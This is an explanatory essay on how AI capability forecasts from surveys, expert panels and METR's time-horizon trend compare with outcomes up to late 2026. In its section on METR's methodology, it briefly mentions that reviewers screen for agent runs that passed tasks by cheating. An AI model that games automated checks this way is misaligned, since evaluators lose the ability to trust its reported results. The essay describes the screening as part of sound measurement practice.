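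If the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Events with a 4% chance do happen, so this one result doesn't prove that the researchers were badly calibrated. But the forecast for publishable theorems was also about 19 years too late, and AI reached both milestones by getting better at the same kind of work. Todd, whose own forecast was also too low, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many of the researchers may have assumed the same. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which jobs would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, the field closest to the respondents' own.

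These two misses may make the surveys look worse than they are. A forecast for 2050 can be scored in 2026 only if the event comes early, so every such forecast that can be scored today will be too late. The failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection have the opposite problem, because they could only be too early. A fair count has to use milestones whose forecast dates have passed or are passing now.

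The 2016 survey supplies some. Five of its tasks are fairly easy to score:

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | About on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Respondents in 2023 still expected a wait | Late |
| Write simple, readable programs in Python | About 2024 | Language models did so by 2021 | Early |
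| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Language models did so by 2023 | Slightly early |
| Write a high-school essay that gets a good mark | 2026 | Language models did so by 2023 | Early |

Three of the five tasks were achieved early, though by only one to three years, one was about on time and one was late. The sample is small, and someone else could reasonably date a result a year earlier or later. Still, the researchers forecast these tasks much better than they forecast mathematics. They did best when the task was specific and less than ten years away, as Levy did with his chess bet.

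Poker is the only contest of strategy among the five tasks, and none of them resembles the dock strike. Progress in mathematics is weak evidence about the strike. A computer can check within hours whether a proof is correct, so a machine can learn from a great many attempts, but no one can check a wage settlement that way.

### The AAAI panel on scaling

For a panel report of March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked whether existing methods could produce AGI rather than when it would arrive. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

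The panel's reasons were that systems of the time had trouble planning over long periods, learning continually from experience and coping with situations unlike their training data, and that larger models might not acquire these abilities. Long-term planning matters most for strategy. A negotiator who can't keep a plan going for months will do badly in a long strike, however good each offer is.

A respondent among the 76% could still have expected AGI soon, believing that scaling would fail but that researchers would find something better within three years. The figure is a share of people, so it doesn't mean that the respondents gave scaling a 24% chance.

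Whether the majority is right depends partly on what counts as scaling a current approach. Todd lists four sources of progress that have continued since early 2025: training models on more data, rewarding them for successful attempts at problems, letting them reason for longer before answering, and giving them tools for working through many steps. If only the first counts as scaling, the majority may well be right, and AGI could still arrive soon through the other three. If all four count, the mathematical results are evidence against part of the panel's case, because no training data contained a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. They are weaker evidence about planning over months against people who are trying to spoil the plan.

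## The LEAP forecasting panel and how its short-term forecasts fared

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute questions the same people about once a month and offers prizes for accuracy. AI Impacts, by contrast, pays its survey respondents the same amount whether or not their forecasts come true, and the group that answers changes from one survey to the next. Some of LEAP's questions had deadlines only months away, so many of the forecasts can already be compared with events. The panel mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, yet in the spring of 2026 its experts still expected AGI around 2050.

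### Who is on the panel

In LEAP's first three rounds, or waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency.

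An expert who answers every survey for a year earns $2,000. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as AI Impacts' survey takes. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Panellists also explain their answers in writing.

The experts who joined differed somewhat from those the institute invited. Of those who answered the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Another difference was that 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. When the institute reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, the results hardly changed. Profession also made little difference, and economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people who build AI. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between the four groups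 of experts and found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of them, not much more than chance would produce.

The panel itself judges questions that no measurement can settle. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description in 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But panellists could all have answered 23% while feeling certain that most of the panel would choose something else. The institute changed its wording after readers objected, according to the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

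### The AGI question

The institute worded its AGI question more carefully. In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It is compared with human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better AI advisers.

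The definition covers every such occupation, including labour negotiators. An AI that couldn't do their job at all would not qualify, but one that was weak only at bargaining still might.

| Group | Chance that most panellists agree before 2100 | Median year, if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 |

The experts gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it happens before 2100. Without that assumption, their median would be later than 2050.

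Wave 9 followed almost at once, from 19 May to 10 June. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI, and produced no new date for AGI.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath consists of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. The best AI had solved 19% of them when the institute asked for forecasts in the summer of 2025. The median expert expected 31% by the end of that year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The public expected only 50% by 2030.

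AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and reviewed its forecasts and many others in October 2026. The first score was within the range the experts considered likely, but the second was outside it. The typical expert had given AI a 25% chance of scoring above 93% by the end of 2030, and it did so more than four years before that deadline.

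LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025. These percentages are imprecise because they are based on few problems. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had only 15, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and the best earlier models one each. Even so, experts had expected models to take five years to solve another three or four.

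In Wave 8 the institute also asked about METR's time horizon, this time measured on tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, roughly what the panel had expected by December. Todd had forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and judged in October that this was on track.

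Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a deliberately fast scenario, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by that measure. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

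The forecasts for AI use at work are harder to judge. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the institute had given them a starting figure of 2% for 2024, based on a study whose estimate was later revised to about 4.1%. Their forecast was therefore too low even though they overestimated growth, since they expected AI use to double and it grew by about 40% from the revised starting point.

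| Question | Median forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Experts: 31% | About 40% | Somewhat low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts: 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Much too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | Experts: 14% | At least 33% | Much too low |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too low |
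| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July | Too low |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% | Level too low, growth too high |

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a separate survey. The median forecast in that survey for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also nearly right about a test of AI research skills, but their forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on simple computer use and by 20 on a cybersecurity test.

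Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts, and both probably apply to other people. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. He often hedged by choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible but proved too low when the new trend continued. Second, he thought about benchmark gains in percentage points instead of ratios. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and the same proportional gain would take a score of 10% to 20%, but someone counting percentage points would expect 12%.

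### Scoring the Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey.

For the 2027 deadline, the median expert's Brier score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and the log score is −ln(0.10) = 2.30. A forecaster who had said 50% would do far better:

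| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (a quarter of experts said this or less) | 0.94 | 3.51 |
| 7% (Todd) | 0.86 | 2.66 |
| 10% (median expert) | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 20% (a quarter of experts said this or more) | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

If nobody had solved a problem with AI by the end of 2027, the 10% forecast would have received a Brier penalty of 0.01, and the 50% forecast would still have received 0.25. A 50% forecast therefore has a better expected Brier score than a 10% forecast only if the true chance was above 30%. The forecasts for 2030 and 2040 can also be scored now, at 0.64 and 0.16, but the same event settled all three, so together they are one test of the panel's judgement.

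Many forecasters who gave low probabilities started from the historical rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes. That is about 4% a year, or 9% for the 28 months to the end of 2027, so the median forecast was close to the rate at which people had solved these problems without AI. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. A different company solved Navier–Stokes first, within a few months of the date he had suggested.

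Other low forecasts had little to do with AI's ability. The Clay institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize, so many forecasters thought 2027 was almost impossible. If the question required an award, they were right, because a solution published in September 2026 can't win one before September 2028. The 10% forecast would then earn a Brier score of 0.01. But the question as worded asks about solving a problem, and on that reading these forecasters were scored on an event they hadn't tried to forecast.

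### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had seen forecasters underestimate AI before. From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

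Four of the questions concerned AI's test results. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
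| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the Olympiad result, the specialists had a log penalty of 2.5 and the superforecasters had one of 3.8. A good record in world politics evidently didn't help much with AI, which fits Kahneman and Klein's point that people can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a similar one.

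But over all 38 questions, the specialists were only about as accurate as the superforecasters. The specialists also expected more progress in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The median specialist predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

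Neither group's members, taken individually, beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either. This supports extending trends, though less strongly than it seems to, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

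The institute found no relationship between how accurately people had forecast the near future and how worried they were about human extinction. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust. The finding concerns risks by 2100, not dates for AGI, but it is a reason not to assume that the most accurate forecaster of next year's benchmarks will also best predict when AGI arrives.

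Forecasting is part of what Bostrom calls strategizing, and machines have probably caught up with superforecasters on at least one test of it, ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by AI systems with forecasts by people. LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. By July the Forecasting Research Institute had concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, is more cautious about such results. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI, and complains that the institute's summary of the fifth wave left out the reservations of Good Judgment's members.

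### Company leaders

According to Todd's review, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most over the past 18 months. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that when a leader said something would happen in six months, people who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

An anonymous website that grades well-known predictions about AI gives much worse grades. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled predictions, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failed predictions came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and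 Elon Musk of xAI that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The website collects the "loudest" predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never comes true. Todd measures how late the forecasts were. His measure is more useful to a government deciding how soon to prepare, although five predictions are too few to show much on either measure.

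Neither verdict covers the leaders' main predictions about AGI, because most of the deadlines have not passed. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and Hassabis said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years. Musk put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%".

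### Why the panel still says 2050

One possible reason is that panellists don't think test scores are good evidence of how AI will perform in jobs. Some of their written explanations support this. One expert compared the economy to a shipping route, in which a bottleneck at the Suez Canal becomes more costly as traffic elsewhere increases. Others expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics and programming but to keep struggling with "the messy open world", of which the dock strike is an example. Someone with these views could reasonably leave their date for AGI unchanged even after seeing AI reach 94% on FrontierMath.

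The shipping argument explains slow economic change better than it explains a late arrival of AGI, because LEAP's definition requires a system that can do the work, whether or not many firms use it. If the whole panel had distinguished sharply between tests and jobs, its forecasts for the tests should have been high, but they were low too. The distinction is therefore more persuasive as a reason to keep the 2050 date than as an explanation of how the panel chose it.

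The definition explains some of the delay. Every non-physical occupation has to pass, so the date depends on the hardest one, and then more than half the panel has to agree that it has passed. In a footnote, the institute instead describes the standard as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. But Amodei's "almost all humans at almost all things" is about as demanding, and he expected it more than twenty years earlier, so definitions can't account for much of that gap.

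Panellists also seem to change their minds slowly. In the first and eighth waves, nine months apart, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for technologies of the millennium. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts in 2022, but by 2026 their median date for AGI was the earlier of the two.

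The clearest sign is in two answers about the time horizon. Experts expected the horizon for 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December, doubling about every seven months. Their median forecast for when it would reach eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so even if they meant the first day of 2030, they expected each doubling after 2026 to take at least 29 months, four times as long as before. The superforecasters' median for eight hours was 2028, which implies a doubling time of 10 to 20 months.

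Progress could slow abruptly, and a forecaster who expected that could defend a late date for AGI. But the medians come from separate questions, and many panellists more likely answered each one by intuition than worked out when and why progress would slow. At the seven-month pace they had forecast for the rest of 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027.

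## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

LEAP's panellists expected the growth of AI's time horizon to slow sharply after 2026, but so far it has sped up. METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, and in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project and others base forecasts of AGI on this trend, so those forecasts depend on what METR measures and how far the trend can be extended.

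### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says each task is self-contained and has a clear test of success that a computer can apply. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, examined a set of 228 tasks.

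METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.

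METR then connects the AI model to a program that gives it tools and lets it work in steps, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check for runs in which the model passed by cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. A simple way of writing such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*)^*β*),

where *L* is the length of the task in human time, *H* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *L* equals *H*, the chance of success is 50%, so METR can read the horizon off the curve. Suppose *H* is 10 hours and *β* is 1. The AI then has an 80% chance of completing a task of two and a half hours and a 20% chance of completing one of 40 hours.

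A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person ten hours. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the odds vary from task to task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. Across repeated attempts, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

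### How the doubling time has changed

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and applied it to models going back to 2019. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. By March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period, but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. They wrote that if the results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within five years.

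Later data supported the suspicion that progress had sped up in 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (about four and a half months) in 2025. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by that August, and took the results as a sign that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

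The newest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. It reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which would be closer to 40 hours.

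In March 2025 the horizon was one hour and had been doubling every seven months. Extending that trend by 20 months, or 2.9 doublings, gives a horizon of about seven hours in November 2026. The measured figure is nearly four times that, although METR has changed the tasks in the meantime. The trend forecast was too low, as it had been for Go, because the rate of progress changed.

Ajeya Cotra did better by allowing for such a change. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the older trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent doublings had perhaps been faster, and gave a 60% chance to the range from about 15 to 40 hours. In March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she said her forecast had been too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median,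 so she seems to have been right in January and to have overreacted in March. The comparison isn't exact, because the harder tasks could produce a different horizon for the same model.

METR found that an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted the 2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off. It has seen no sign of levelling, and without one, tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason to leave a ceiling out of the curve, but it isn't evidence that none exists.

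### Extending the line

If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Rearranging the formula gives the time until the horizon reaches a threshold *H*, which is *t* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀). A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times a horizon of 27 hours, so reaching it takes 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take about 22 months, until the autumn of 2028. At seven months each, they would take about 43 months, until the summer of 2030.

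| Threshold | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait if *d* = 3.6 months | Wait if *d* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 months | 81 months |

Kwa and colleagues expected AI to complete month-long tasks within five years. It would do so in about September 2027, two and a half years after they wrote. The table gives eight possible dates for AGI, from September 2027 to August 2033, and METR's data don't show which row to use. Nobody has measured how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a research team or run a union's side of a strike.

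Scott Alexander's point that long projects break down into shorter pieces supports a low threshold, since an AI that can do a month's work reliably might do a year's work a month at a time. METR's definition of a task supports a high one. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. If important work contains many such stretches, dividing it into month-long pieces won't help.

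The required reliability is another choice. Few employers would accept a negotiator who failed half the time. On the illustrative curve above, with *β* = 1, an AI's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% therefore adds two doublings to the wait, or about seven months at the faster rate, and requiring 99% adds 6.6 doublings, or two years. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, METR expects similar trends at higher levels of reliability.

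For a given threshold, errors in the starting figure matter little. If the true horizon today were 13.5 hours instead of 27, every date in the faster column would be 3.6 months later. The doubling time matters much more, especially for the higher thresholds, because any error in it is multiplied by the six or more doublings needed to reach them.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR has the fewest tasks at the lengths where its measurements now matter most. After METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, the set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Even with the larger set, the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central figure. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16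 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

The November update added tasks that would take people much longer, partly to address this problem. But long tasks are expensive to time, because a person who attempts a 100-hour task is busy for two and a half weeks and may still fail, and METR needs more than one attempt.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these uncertain human times matter. METR's analysis treats the length of each task as exactly known and leaves failed human attempts out of the average times. ErnestScribbler let the lengths vary and took the failures into account. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

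The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, they would have finished sooner than a typical professional. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR reports.

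The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI fails some spatial puzzles that people solve very quickly, yet can quickly do other jobs that would take a person extremely long. The paper nonetheless takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reaches a similar view through statistics. It finds that human time predicts fairly well which of METR's tasks an AI will fail, though the relationship has a kink between two and 30 minutes.

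### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the pace at Anthropic

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* provides a second trend, which doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that people can compare models released years apart. A single benchmark can't do this for long, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the maximum. A combined scale can continue as harder benchmarks replace the old ones. But its points have no everyday meaning, which is a drawback for forecasters. Somebody who extends the line to 200 still has to work out what an AI that scores 200 can do, which is even harder than interpreting a 2,000-hour horizon.

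The index is better suited to showing whether progress is speeding up, and METR used a version of it this way inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

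The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the index, which also covers the company's unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval allows for noise in the scores but not for every choice an analyst could make. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

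It is also possible that Anthropic made one large jump and then continued roughly as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, a new family of models, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. The difference matters to forecasters because a steeper slope, unlike a single jump, keeps adding to the total.

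METR's other conclusions depend more on judgement:

| Finding | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in Anthropic's index, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Measurement and a fitted trend |
| The same, with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Measurement and a fitted trend |
| Overall speed-up on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR | Judgement, using the scores and other evidence |
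| Share of the current speed-up that AI caused | Perhaps 80% | Guess |
| Speed-up of the researchers' own labour | Perhaps 10 times | Cotra's inference, not METR's finding |

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That leaves AI's help as the leading candidate, but it doesn't establish the 80% figure. METR calls that figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

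Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster researchers must be working for AI progress to double in speed. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour must then speed up by a factor of between 2² and 3², or four to nine. She rounds this up to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner.

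Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI tools speed up their work about 12 times. The agreement with Cotra's estimate of about ten is encouraging but weak, because staff are guessing how much they would have done without the tools, and Cotra says that much more or much less than ten is plausible. Her calculation is a small mixed model that multiplies one measured input by several assumed ones.

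Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It warns that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. The redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause, as Cotra notes, and its analysis of what might slow progress, in which it saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

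For outsiders, then, the 80% is like expert intuition. The experts had seen far more than anyone else outside the company, and they don't appear to have expected the result. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Clean tests and messy work

Both trends consist mainly of results on tasks with clear answers. METR describes these tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, in which people have to deal with one another and no computer can score the outcome. In METR's original study, AI did worse on the messier tasks. Later work found that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check, since code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to colleagues.

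Real jobs also depend on context. METR's contractors start each task without prior knowledge of the project, so METR describes a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, not someone who has known the project for years. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different starting levels.

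If the growth rate is the same in every field, a lower starting level only delays the date at which AI reaches a given horizon. Suppose an AI's horizon in another field is a hundredth of its horizon in software. Reaching software's current horizon would take log₂ 100 = 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the current pace. But METR measured the trends outside software on tasks it could score, and the work that is hardest to score may not follow them. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the software trend carries over to strategy, where an opponent can respond.

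The November update began to cover work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation, and were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

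A plausible reason for the gap is that, as with proofs and wage settlements, a model can learn from many attempts only if a computer can check them quickly. It may take a year to see the results of choosing a research direction.

The sharpest criticism of the trend is in Naam (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI in research. Naam used the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the time horizons METR would have found for them. At 80% success, those estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as in Google's.

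Part of the gap may come from the conversion, since METR didn't measure these horizons directly. Part of it is to be expected given METR's own caveats, because staff at an AI company work on projects they know well, to standards no test can fully capture. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if horizons in real work were growing at the pace METR measured, they would be about 18 months behind.

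But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is too short to establish a growth rate, and the work that staff give to AI changes as the models improve. If the slower growth continues, though, the lag will lengthen every year, and the dates in the table above will only show when AI can pass the tests. It will become able to do the corresponding work much later.

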